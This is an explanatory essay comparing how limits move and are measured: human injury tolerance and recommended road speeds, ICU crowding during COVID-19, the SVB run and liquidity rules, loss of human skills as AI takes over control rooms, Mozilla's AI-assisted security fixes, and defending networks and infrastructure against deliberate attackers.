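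People differ widely in how easily they are injured. Rizzi and colleagues cite a study of crashes in which the car's velocity changed by 48 km/h. Men over 55 had two and a half times the risk of serious injury that younger men had. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by a British charity, reports that when motorcyclists collide with cars, a 37-year-old reaches a 10% risk of serious injury at a closing speed of 48 km/h, and a 65-year-old reaches it at about 30 km/h.

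The limit also varies by sex. Paez-Granados and Billard report that the risk of a broken shin is 1.68 times as high for women under 40 as for men of the same age. Whether children are more vulnerable than adults depends on what hits them. In British crashes, child pedestrians were less likely to die than adults, but in the robot tests the child dummy fared worse than the adult one because the robot reached its chest and head.

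The 1999 speeds did not explicitly account for age. Rizzi and colleagues admit that the speeds they recommend would still put very old people in cars at higher risk. They suggest seat belts that press less hard on the chest, or possibly rear-facing seats like those small children use. An ageing population also lowers the average limit, even if 70-year-olds remain as strong as ever.

### Two answers for a head-on crash

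Rizzi and colleagues cite two estimates of injury risk for car occupants that seem hard to reconcile. Using data from American crashes, Doecke and colleagues found a 10% risk of serious injury in a head-on crash at an impact speed of 53 km/h. Stigson and colleagues used data from Swedish crash recorders and found a 10% risk of moderate or worse injury at a change of velocity of 28 km/h.

Impact speed is how fast a car is moving when it hits something. Change of velocity, or delta-v, is how much its velocity changes during the collision. If two cars with masses m₁ and m₂ meet at a closing speed c and don't bounce apart, the first car's change of velocity is

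Δv₁ = c × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

A car's change in velocity during a crash, called delta-v, predicts injury better than its speed before the crash because delta-v takes account of the other vehicle. If two identical cars collide head-on, both travelling at 50 km/h, each changes velocity by 50 km/h. If one weighs 1,200 kg and the other 1,800 kg, the lighter car changes by 60 km/h and the heavier one by 40. If a car travelling at 50 km/h hits the side of an identical stationary car, each changes by only 25.

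But in a head-on crash between equal cars at equal speeds, the two measures are almost the same, so converting between them can't explain the gap between 53 and 28. Part of the remaining gap comes from which injuries the researchers counted. Moderate injuries happen at lower speeds than serious ones, and when a car is hit from behind, the risk of lasting whiplash reaches 10% at a speed change of about 15 km/h. The two studies also used cars and crashes from different countries.

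Estimates of the human limit differ even when researchers count the same injuries. For a 10% risk of serious injury in a head-on crash between equal cars, Road Safety Foundation lists estimates of 30, 56 and 70–75 km/h. The study behind the lowest figure covered crashes in which a car was damaged badly enough to need towing. The one behind the highest covered modern cars with good safety ratings and included an estimate of the crashes in which nobody was hurt. Leaving out harmless crashes makes a speed look more dangerous, much as leaving out safe nights makes a nurse's caseload look more dangerous.

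The limit also depends heavily on what risk is considered acceptable. On Doecke and colleagues' curve, choosing 1% instead of 10% lowers the speed from 53 km/h to 28 km/h. Most researchers use 10% because crash records contain too few serious injuries at low speeds to estimate smaller risks well. The Road Safety Foundation accepts that some people would still die or suffer life-changing injuries at the 10% level.

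### Lower impact speeds and faster cars

The 1999 table was based on the assumption that a car hits things at the speed it was travelling. Eugensson and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2011, when they proposed speeds for cars built from 2020 onwards. They expected these cars to brake automatically before a crash, so that they could travel faster and still hit people with less force.

Rizzi and colleagues did the same for cars built from 2030, which they expect to set the minimum standard on Swedish roads by about 2050. Seven experts discussed each type of collision and agreed on a figure, mostly by reasoning rather than by analysing new crash data. For head-on crashes, the sum was

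travel speed = acceptable impact speed + speed lost through braking

For a crash between two cars, they accepted an impact at 60 km/h and expected braking to remove 20 km/h, which gives a travel speed of 80 km/h. For a crash between a car and a heavy goods vehicle, they accepted only 30 km/h for each, which gives a travel speed of 50 km/h.

For pedestrians, they set the acceptable impact speed at zero, because even a slow car can knock someone over, and hitting the road can badly injure them. The robot tests support this. When the dummies fell, their heads hit the ground hard enough to imply a more than 50% chance of serious head injury in one of three adult trials and seven of 14 child trials. Slower impacts didn't reliably prevent such blows. But a dummy can't put its hands out to break its fall, so the tests probably exaggerate the danger for a healthy adult.

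Even with an acceptable impact speed of zero, the experts allow cars to travel at 40 km/h on urban streets with clear views, because they expect the car to stop in time. That is 10 km/h faster than they allowed in 1999. In pedestrian areas and beside parked cars that could hide someone, they want cars to travel at 5–7 km/h.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on conditions. Suppose a car at 40 km/h takes half a second to detect a pedestrian and brake fully, then slows at 8.8 m/s². It needs almost 13 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 24 km/h. On ice with a quarter of the grip, it hits them at about 37 km/h. The experts therefore also want cars to slow down automatically on slippery roads or where the view is poor, with no driver override. They acknowledge that people could challenge the assumption that cars will do this by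 2030.

The British experts brought together by the Road Safety Foundation in 2025 didn't count on braking. They pointed out that many of today's cars will still be on the road in 20 years, and that automatic brakes may have very little time to act in a head-on crash. The table compares their recommendations with the earlier ones, in km/h.

| Possible collision | 1999 | Sweden 2023, for cars built from 2030 | Britain 2025, without relying on automatic braking |
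|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 | 40 with clear views, otherwise 5–7 | 32, or 16 where pedestrians are especially numerous or vulnerable |
| Side impact between cars | 50 | 60 | 48 |
| Head-on between cars | 70 | 80 | 48 |
| Head-on between a car and a heavy goods vehicle | Not given | 50 | 32 |

The recommended speed for a road where cars can meet head-on differs by 32 km/h between the last two columns, although one expert, Johan Strandroth, took part in both groups. Both groups were designing for the same human body but made different assumptions about the cars.

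### How much of the contrast with institutions survives

The body's limit does seem to be stable. Rosén and Sander compared the speeds at which cars had hit pedestrians who died. The median was 57 km/h in the recent German data, and between 50 and 60 km/h in British data from the 1960s and 1970s and in Australian data from 1981. This evidence is indirect, because the median also depends on how fast people drive, but it gives no sign that bodies have become much stronger or weaker.

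Because human tolerance is so stable, researchers could go back to pedestrian crashes from the 1960s, correct the figures for the missing survivors, and get results that were still useful 40 years later. If tolerance had been halving every few years, they would have struggled to tell a biased sample from a real change.

Setting a limit for either bodies or institutions involves choosing an acceptable risk. Road engineers choose between a 1% and a 10% risk, and between protecting an average adult and protecting a frail one, much as a government chooses a nurse-to-patient ratio. Both kinds of limit also need revision, and recommended speeds have changed with the cars and with the available evidence. The main difference is that road engineers can revise their figures every decade or so, while a hospital may have to do it several times a year.

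A barrier down the middle of a road removes a danger altogether. Where planners can't do that, they need an estimate of the limit that stays accurate long enough to act on. The human body changes slowly, so road engineers have far more time to get their estimate right than people estimating an institution's limits have.

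## How far and how fast institutional limits move

Planners have less time with institutions than with the human body, but how much less depends on why a limit is moving. Investment, such as training more nurses, raises limits over years, while improvisation, such as putting beds in a hospital's recovery rooms, can raise them in days. A bed count doesn't distinguish improvised capacity from permanent capacity, even though patients in improvised beds may get worse care.

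### Beds and nurses in the pandemic

Suppose the hospital with 20 intensive-care beds, each with its own nurse, faces a new epidemic. Within a week it opens 20 more beds in its recovery rooms, but it can find only six more nurses with intensive-care training. The number of beds has doubled, but the number of patients who can have their own trained nurse has risen by 30%, from 20 to 26. If 40 patients arrive, each trained nurse looks after about one and a half on average. If four nurses then catch the disease, only 22 patients can have their own nurse, although the hospital still has 40 beds.

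Evidence from Austria suggests that running intensive-care units over capacity was more dangerous during the pandemic than before. *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* covers 415,584 admissions to 144 units between 2013 and 2022. From 2020 to 2022, patients in units above 100% occupancy had an 18% higher hazard of death than those in units 76–100% full. Over the whole decade, the hazard was only 6% higher, which could be due to chance. This may be because an overfull unit can normally borrow staff from a quieter one, but in a pandemic all the units fill up together.

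In the same data, more slack sometimes went with a higher risk of death. Compared with patients in units that were 76–100% full, the hazard of death was 9% higher for those in units at most half full and 10% higher for those in units between half and three-quarters full. Staff who see too few patients may get out of practice, as Wildavsky would have expected.

Other studies link crowding to deaths among COVID-19 patients. Soria, Galimberti and colleagues (2021), in *The high volume of patients admitted during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, found that a high number of patients was independently harmful at a large hospital in northern Italy. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* used a "surge index" to measure the strain COVID-19 put on hospitals in two Canadian provinces. In Ontario, the average index rose fifty-fold in eight months, from 0.12 in August 2020 to 6.03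 in April 2021. COVID-19 patients were more likely to die when the index was high (adjusted odds ratio 1.80).

It is less clear whether the strain harmed other patients. In the Canadian hospitals, deaths from five other conditions did not rise with the index. But *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* found that during the first wave, from March to May 2020, the odds of dying after surgery increased by 38% more in US hospitals with a very high COVID-19 burden than in those with a low burden. The extra deaths were among urgent and emergency patients, and there was no clear increase among those having planned operations. Hospitals can postpone planned operations until they have enough staff, which may be why those patients were safer.

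Crowding may not have caused all of these deaths, because patients who arrive during a surge may also be sicker. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* found signs of this among more than 7,000 patients. Their adjusted risk of death rose during the winter surge of 2020–21 and returned to its earlier level in the spring, so any damage the surge did to care lasted months rather than years.

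Meanwhile, treatment was improving. *Surge effects and survival to hospital discharge in critical care patients* followed 620 people with COVID-19 in intensive care at 26 hospitals in the western United States. Survival rose from 60.0% in the first two weeks of the study, which began in late February 2020, to 67.6% in the last two weeks, which ended in mid-May. Doctors were probably learning how to treat a new disease, which took weeks. A hospital can add a bed faster than that, but training an intensive-care nurse takes longer.

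### A bank that fails because people expect it to

Customers may withdraw their money because they have heard that their bank is running out of cash, whereas patients don't fall ill because they have heard that a hospital is running out of beds. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of how a sound bank can fail. In the model, the bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends the money for long periods, which works as long as few customers need cash at once.

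Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank, which lends out the whole $100,000. The loans will be worth $200,000 in a year, but if the bank calls them in early, it gets back only what it lent. It promises $1,200 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left at the end of the year. Twenty-five people need their money early. The bank calls in $30,000 of loans to pay them, the other $70,000 grows to $140,000, and the 75 people who waited get about $1,867 each.

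Now suppose people start to worry that others will withdraw. If w people withdraw early, each person who waits gets

2 × (100,000 − 1,200w) / (100 − w)

dollars. With 66 early withdrawals, that is $1,224, slightly better than the $1,200 for withdrawing. With 67, it is $1,188. Anyone who expects at least 67 withdrawals should therefore withdraw too, even if they don't need the money. If everybody does, the bank pays 83 people in full, gives the next one $400 and has nothing for the last 16.

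The bank has the same loans and customers in both cases. It can survive up to 66 withdrawals, but whether it gets more depends on whether people expect it to. Road engineers don't have this problem, because drivers don't speed up when they hear how easily pedestrians are injured.

The bank in the model can also become safer without changing its loans. If the government guarantees every deposit, the 75 people who can wait have no reason to run. The bank could instead announce that it will stop paying after 25 early withdrawals, so everyone who waits knows there will be enough left. But then it has to know in advance how many people will need their money early, and if 35 do, ten will go without.

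### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its failure, its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of the new deposits were uninsured, and SVB invested most of the money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began withdrawing money. On 8 March 2023 the group announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and was trying to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

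SVB actually lost about a quarter of its deposits. The often-quoted figure of 85% in two days comes from the same numbers but includes withdrawals that managers were still expecting. Washington Mutual, a bank that failed in 2008, lost $19 billion over 16 days, so SVB still lost more than 30 times as much per day. SVB's customers knew one another, shared their worries on social media and could move money online.

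Regulators had already tried to set a limit for this kind of strain. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR):

LCR = high-quality liquid assets / net outflows expected in a 30-day stress

A bank's liquidity coverage ratio must be at least 100%, which means its liquid assets (cash and anything it can quickly turn into cash) must cover the net outflows assumed for 30 days of stress. The rule assumes that a bank loses between 3% and 40% of its deposits in that time, depending on the type of deposit. The Basel Committee's *The 2023 banking turmoil and liquidity risk* (2024) compares these assumptions with real runs. In a single day, SVB's British subsidiary lost 30% of its deposits and Signature Bank in New York lost 20%. The Committee warns that these figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because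 each bank had a different mix of deposits. Governments also stepped in early, so nobody knows how much more the banks would have lost.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) requirement. A 2018 law and the rules that followed it had exempted most US banks of its size, and a reduced version would have applied to SVB only from late 2023. The Federal Reserve estimates that in February 2023 the bank would have passed the reduced version with a ratio of 102.5% and failed the full one with 82.6%, a shortfall of about $14 billion.

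The full rule might not have saved the bank, because it was designed for a much slower run than the one that happened. If $14 billion was 17.4% of the requirement, the whole requirement was about $80 billion. A bank with exactly that much in liquid assets could have paid out the $40 billion withdrawn on 9 March, but less than half of what managers expected to lose the next day. It would have survived longer, and having to publish its ratio might have led it to act differently in earlier months.

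Kupiec (2023), a critic of the Fed's account, went further in testimony to the US Senate, arguing that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure. On his reading of SVB's public reports, the bank was probably already insolvent with its securities valued at market prices, and anyone could have seen it. If he is right, SVB's customers had a good reason to withdraw their money, unlike those of the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model, which would have survived if people had stayed calm. The fear that others would withdraw first gave SVB's customers a reason to do it that day.

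### Measuring the wrong margin

The run took two days, but the bank's margin had been shrinking for about a year. The Fed estimates that SVB's full LCR fell from 99.3% in March 2022 to 82.6% eleven months later, or about 1.7% a month. That is close to the slowest drift in the example of the court learning from incidents. In between, the ratio swung much more than this, dropping to 73.2% in September 2022 and returning to 97.0% by November. Someone who looked only in November would have thought the trouble was over.

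SVB had another warning in April 2022, when it breached an internal limit on its exposure to interest rates. It responded by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. From July it repeatedly failed its own stress tests of whether it had enough cash, and its managers responded partly by switching to less conservative assumptions. Both changes improved the measured safety margin without improving the real one. The Federal Reserve quotes a director who told supervisors that "controls always lag growth".

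Supervisors were slow too. They had 31 unresolved findings against the group when it failed, about three times as many as at similar firms. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its weaknesses, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it. The bank had not arranged to borrow quickly from the Fed's "discount window", which lends to banks against collateral, and had not tested borrowing from it in 2022. The Fed thinks better preparation would have made the failure more orderly but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

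Even a bank that met the LCR could need its liquid assets for things other than deposit withdrawals. Credit Suisse, which did have to meet it, lost 25% of its deposits in seven days in the same month. Other institutions also demanded more money up front before settling payments with it, and incoming payments arrived late. The Basel Committee estimates that these extra needs came to almost as much as the entire outflow the LCR assumed for the group's main operating bank, which left much less to cover withdrawals.

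### What regulators have changed since

Three years later, in March 2026, the Basel Committee was still exploring policy options and had not adjusted the international rule, the LCR, for the new speed of runs. *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, reports that withdrawals had far exceeded the LCR's assumptions. Switzerland moved faster. Under a law passed before the crisis, its regulator can now require particular banks to hold extra liquid assets, and new requirements have applied to the affected banks since the start of 2024.

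The United States is moving partly in the other direction. In 2023 regulators proposed tougher capital rules for large banks but never finalised them after fierce industry opposition, according to Business Standard's *US Fed proposes easing bank capital rules to free funds for lending* (2026). The proposals that replaced them in March 2026 would lower core capital requirements by 5.2% for the two size categories that include banks like SVB (ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026)). Michael Barr, the only Fed governor to vote against them, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise".

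One part of the package does respond to SVB: it would make certain large banks count gains and losses on some securities in their capital before selling those securities (EIN Presswire's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*). By the Fed's figures, an older version of this rule would have lowered SVB's main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%. The rule would have made the bank's reported margin more accurate without changing its wealth.

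US officials also want to change the LCR itself by letting banks count some of what they could borrow at the discount window. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators set sights on liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026) reports the Treasury's argument that large banks now keep 25% of their balance sheets in safe assets, compared with roughly 10% before the 2008 crisis, and that this reduces lending. In June, the head of the US deposit insurer pointed out that SVB had also shown that banks can't always sell securities fast enough. But he admitted that banks avoid the window because borrowing there looks like a sign of trouble. Ni (2026) describes this as an unsolved problem in *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*. By mid-October, Bautzer (2026) was calling the change imminent in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*.

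Whether counting a potential Fed loan as liquidity would raise a bank's real limit depends on whether the bank is prepared and willing to borrow. A bank that has moved its collateral to the Fed and practised borrowing can get cash in hours, which SVB could not. If a bank counts the loan on paper but is afraid to ask for it, it has gained nothing, and it is worse off if it holds less cash as a result.

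### Losing the people who could take over

Some limits fall so gradually that nobody notices until a machine fails. Suppose a power company's control room receives 60 requests an hour and has ten operators, who can each handle ten. The company then installs an AI system that can handle 200 requests an hour and keeps three operators to supervise it. Over several years the load grows to 90. On an ordinary day the control room has more spare capacity than it had before the AI system was installed. But if the system fails, the three operators can handle only 30 requests an hour, and the other 60 go unanswered. The operators may handle even fewer if they haven't done the work by hand for years.

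The company has raised this control room's limit with AI by lowering its limit without AI. Pendleton and colleagues expect something similar in US critical infrastructure, where they think AI will gradually displace human labour and leave people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. They want companies and governments to act before going back becomes too difficult and expensive. They also note that AI depends on the electricity and telecommunications it helps to run, so a blackout might disable the system that operators need to restore power.

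Keeping an off switch doesn't solve this. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion article, distinguishes the power to override a machine from the ability to carry on without it. An operator who can turn the AI off may still have no other source of information and no recent practice working without it. The article suggests that control rooms should sometimes work without part of their AI to find out which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop. A control room that did this every few months would measure its second limit.

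SciTechDaily's *Replacing Humans With Machines Is Leaving Truckloads of Food To Rot* describes how food distribution firms lose the skill when they treat manual procedures as a cost and stop training staff to use them. After a ransomware attack on the meat company JBS in 2021, plants stopped work even though the animals, workers and buildings were all still there.

The best-documented case predates modern AI. Many US state governments ran their unemployment systems on COBOL, a language that few colleges still taught. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep the payments going, according to RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026). The number of people who could repair these systems had dwindled over several decades, and the states found out how few were left during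 the surge in claims.

RAND adds that a forecast can lower a limit even if it turns out to be wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them, a prediction that now looks premature. Students who believe such predictions won't spend years training for a job they expect to vanish. Their choices are sensible, but they can cause a shortage before machines can do the work, just as depositors who fear a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

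RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers, with paid training places, regular drills and recertification, and written records of how the work is done. It admits that such a reserve will look wasteful most of the time. The evidence for it is a plausible mechanism and a few examples, since none of these sources measures how fast operators lose their skills or how often AI systems will fail. If failures are very rare and short, a company might reasonably accept a smaller reserve, though it should at least know how small the reserve has become.

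### Twenty times as many repairs

AI can also help an institution do far more than before. In 2025 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). In February and March 2026 it fixed 60 to 70 a month, and in April it fixed 423.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how this happened. Earlier AI models raised so many false alarms that Mozilla couldn't use them on a large scale. Newer models can write a small test, run it and discard any suspected flaw that the test doesn't confirm. Mozilla built a system that sends many copies of a model to examine different files, removes duplicate reports and passes the rest to engineers. Because Mozilla had already built this system with publicly available models, it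 could use Anthropic's Mythos model almost as soon as it got access. Mythos found 271 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in April. Mozilla gave 180 of these a severity rating for flaws that a user might trigger just by visiting a web page, although an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

The April figure shows only that Mozilla could fix at least 423 flaws that month. The twenty-fold increase in fixes doesn't mean its limit rose twenty-fold, because its engineers may have been able to fix more than 21.5 flaws a month in 2025 if anyone had found them. Air traffic researchers had the same difficulty, since they could learn little from quiet sectors about how many aircraft the controllers could handle.

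Part of the increase also came from improvisation. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes "a lot of work and long days". Mozilla can keep using the new search system next year, but its engineers can't work long days forever. They may not have to, since some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old and that backlog should eventually shrink. Mozilla had also removed some of the danger beforehand by changing the browser's structure, which blocked a whole class of attacks that the AI models kept attempting, much as Leveson's incompatible connectors prevent a nurse from joining the wrong tubes.

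Smaller software projects may struggle more. Mozilla says that a few months earlier, AI-written reports of flaws were known mostly for being plausible but wrong, and that they were easy to produce but took experts a long time to check. A project run by two volunteers could receive hundreds of reports, genuine or not, with no extra engineers to handle them. Finding a flaw also helps users only once they install the fix. Because some people are slow to update, Mozilla normally keeps the details private for several months.

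### Comparing the speeds

The cases don't share a unit, so the sizes in the table can't be ranked against one another. The times are easier to compare.

| What moved | Direction | Size of change | Time taken | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of COVID-19 patients in intensive care, western US | Up | 60.0% to 67.6% | Under three months | Probably better treatment as doctors learned |
| Safety of overfull intensive-care units, Austria | Down | 18% higher hazard of death | During 2020–2022 | Probably too few staff for the patients |
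| SVB's liquid assets relative to the full LCR requirement | Down | 99.3% to 82.6% | 11 months | Withdrawals and weak management |
| Withdrawals from SVB (a load) | Up | 85% of deposits, including those expected | 2 days | Fear about losses, spreading among connected customers |
| Number of programmers who know COBOL | Down | No figure | Decades | Colleges stopped teaching it |
| Firefox security repairs | Up | 21.5 to 423 a month | About four months | AI tools, engineers and long days |

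SVB's load moved over two days and its limit over eleven months, so the load moved more than a hundred times as fast. A supervisor who measured the bank's liquid assets every month could have followed the limit but would have missed the run. This supports the Basel Committee's suggestion that supervisors should be able to monitor withdrawals daily, or even within the day, when a bank is under stress. For COBOL programmers, a count every few years would have been enough, but nobody made one.

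Mozilla, the institution in the table that was using AI itself, improved the fastest. Its monthly repairs doubled more than four times in about four months, while the load in the earlier comparison of load and limit doubled only once in that time. Mozilla could do this because software engineers can test a repair and send it to users within weeks, and because the AI model that found the flaws also produced the evidence they needed to fix them. A court can't test and introduce changes to how its judges work as quickly. It might use AI to sort filings or check documents, but it would still have to measure how often the AI made mistakes before relying on it for decisions about people's liberty.

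Planners should also record how long an institution can keep up a new level of performance. If Mozilla's engineers could manage 423 repairs in April but only 200 a month over a year, a plan based on April would assume more than twice the capacity they could sustain. A hospital could likewise report how many patients it can treat for two days, two weeks and a whole winter.

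## Whether a limit survives a deliberate attacker

A hospital that knows how many patients it can treat for two days, two weeks and a whole winter is fairly well prepared for an epidemic, because an epidemic isn't timed to exploit gaps in staffing. It may be less prepared for a criminal trying to extort money, who could study the staff rota and plan the attack around it. Road engineers don't have this difficulty, because the human body's limit is the same whatever the driver intends.

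Suppose a hospital needs four extra nurses whenever its computers are down, and it can find them on all but 18 nights of the year. An accidental failure has about a 5% chance of falling on one of those nights. A criminal who has seen the rota can choose one of them every time, so every deliberate shutdown could overwhelm the hospital. Someone working from accident records would expect only about one shutdown in twenty to do so.

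### Concentrating protection or spreading it

Attackers can choose the place as well as the time, which changes how a defender should spend money. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) conclude that a defender protecting several sites against chance should concentrate money where each pound prevents the most expected damage, but one facing an opponent should spread it to reduce the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable.

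For example, suppose a health service has two data centres. Losing the northern one would cost £100 million and losing the southern one £60 million. Each £1 million spent protecting a site reduces the loss there by £10 million, and the service has £6 million to spend. The annual chance of a flood is 1% in the north and 3% in the south.

| How the service spends £6 million | Average yearly loss from floods | Loss if an attacker picks the worse site |
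|---|---|---|
| All in the south | £1 million | £100 million |
| In proportion to the possible losses (£3.75 million north, £2.25 million south) | £1.75 million | £62.5 million |
| £5 million north, £1 million south | £2 million | £50 million |

Someone planning only for floods would spend the whole budget in the south, where a flood is three times as likely. An attacker would then destroy the unprotected northern centre. The last plan halves the damage an attacker can do but doubles the average loss from floods. Golany and his co-authors note that dividing money proportionally, which is common in practice, isn't the best answer to either threat.

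Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give a formula for the last plan. If an attack on site i would cost b and each unit of protection reduces that by a, the defender should spend

x = (b − θ) / a

on every site where b is greater than θ, and nothing elsewhere. The defender chooses θ so that the spending uses up the budget. Here θ is £50 million, which is what an attacker can still destroy at either centre. A third centre worth £40 million would get no protection, because an attacker could do more damage at the other two. If the budget grows, the best amount for each site never falls, so the service can build up its defences without moving any of them. With two kinds of protection, such as guards and backups, this is no longer always true.

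The model assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and that the defender knows what each site is worth. A criminal seeking a ransom might prefer a less valuable site whose owner is more likely to pay. But the basic point applies to limits as well as budgets. If a country's hospitals have an average of six spare intensive-care beds, that figure can help a planner estimate how they would cope with scattered accidents, but an attacker will look for a hospital with no spare beds.

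Attackers can also do research before they act. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker choosing between two targets, such as port cities. Both sides believe an attack on the first has a 30% chance of success and an attack on the second 60%. A successful attack on an unprotected port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at either.

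If the attacker has to act on those probabilities, he will choose the second port, so the defender should protect it heavily. But if he can find out in advance whether an attack there would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and tries the first port instead. Brown and Cox calculate that protecting both ports lightly would then save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 from protecting only the second. Knowing this in advance also raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 60% to 72%, although the ports themselves are unchanged.

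A defender's own analysis can also help the attacker. Brown and Cox point out that an expert ranking of the most likely attacks can be self-defeating, because an attacker who knows the ranking may avoid the top-ranked attacks, expecting the defender to be ready for them. Tolerance limits could create the same problem. If a bank published its four-hour tolerance and the tests it had failed, its customers could judge it better, but an attacker could also use the information to decide how to bring it down.

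### Networks with a few hubs

Institutions depend on one another, so planners might also want to know how many hospitals, banks or data centres a country can lose before the rest can't work together. Physicists have a formula for a simple version of this problem. They treat the system as a network of nodes joined by links and remove nodes at random until the network breaks into small, separate pieces. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, show that this happens when the share of nodes removed reaches

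1 − 1/(κ − 1)

where κ is the mean of the squared number of links per node, divided by the mean number of links.

κ is the number of links you would find, on average, at a node you had reached by following a link. It is higher than the ordinary average because well-connected nodes are easier to reach. You arrived along one of the links, so κ − 1 lead onwards. The network holds together as long as, on average, at least one of those onward links goes to a node that still works.

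In a network with links placed at random and an average of four per node, the mean of the squared number of links per node is 20, so κ is 20/4, or 5. A node reached through one link therefore leads on to four others on average. When 75% of the nodes have failed, only one of those four still works on average, and the network breaks apart. For random networks, the review *Network resilience* (2020) gives a shorter formula, 1 − 1/(average number of links per node), which also gives 75%.

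Many real networks have hubs, a few nodes with far more links than the others. Hubs make κ much larger, and random failures seldom hit them because there are so few. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the Internet could lose more than 99% of its nodes at random before its connected part collapsed.

A network with hubs, which are nodes with many links, copes much worse with an attacker who removes the hubs first than with random failures. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared simulated networks that each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average number of steps between two nodes, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random again made no difference, but removing the best-connected 2.5%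 more than tripled the average number of steps.

| Network | Share lost at random before it breaks apart | Share lost, best-connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Random links, average of four | 75% | 28–36% |
| Hubs, average of four | No clear breaking point | 18% |
| The Internet around 2000 | Over 99% | 3% |

Albert and colleagues give 28% as the breaking point for the random network without distinguishing random failure from attack. That figure can't be right for random failure, where the formula gives 75%. A similar calculation for removing the best-connected nodes first gives about 36%, which is closer, so the 28% probably describes an attack.

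Hubs matter this much because they hold so many of the links. A formula in Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, implies that in a network shaped like the Internet, removing the best-connected 3% of nodes cuts about 31% of the remaining nodes' links.

These percentages may not hold for real infrastructure. The review considers only which nodes are connected, not what flows between them. When a power station fails, the others have to supply its customers and may fail too, so a grid could collapse long before losing 75% of its nodes. The review also reports that Southern California's power grid doesn't have the hub pattern, because cost and physical constraints limit how many lines one node can have. An attack on its best-connected nodes should therefore do less damage than the hub model predicts.

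The Internet figure has a different problem. Each node on that map is a whole network, such as a telephone company's, so removing 3% of them would mean disabling about 186 organisations' networks at once, including the largest. The model treats each removal as equally easy, but big companies can usually afford better protection than small ones.

Planners also shouldn't treat the breaking point as the tolerance limit, because serious harm starts earlier. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, a follow-up to the work by Cohen's team, finds that an attack becomes disruptive before the network reaches its threshold. If a hospital needs a test result in ten minutes, a connection to the laboratory that still works may be too slow to deliver it in time.

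These objections weaken the numbers more than they weaken the contrast between accident and attack. Suppose 100 hospitals buy their patient-record systems from 20 companies. One company supplies 62 hospitals, and the other 19 supply two each. If one company fails at random, it takes down five hospitals on average, but usually only two. An attacker can choose the company that supplies 62. Incident records may not show this risk, because ten random failures have a 60% chance of all missing the largest company (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

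### Stating the attacker in advance

The best evidence that people can design a limit to withstand attackers comes from nuclear power in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that every plant must be able to defeat. The description covers their number, training, weapons and tactics, according to *Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2006 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

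The NRC draws on information from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes the imagined attackers as a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives. The NRC keeps the details secret, which prevents the defender's analysis from helping an attacker.

The NRC revised its assumed threat in April 2003, about 19 months after the September 2001 attacks. In 2005, Congress passed a law listing what the agency had to consider in a further revision. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* reports that the April 2007 version assumed, among other changes, that attackers could split into several teams and enter from several directions.

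The design basis threat is the most severe attack that a nuclear plant's own guards must be able to repel. By implication, the government is responsible for anything worse. This division is useful because no private company could defend itself against every possible enemy, and a company required to do so couldn't know when it had done enough. Hospitals face the same question about cyberattacks, since it isn't obvious how severe an attack by a foreign intelligence service they should be able to withstand alone.

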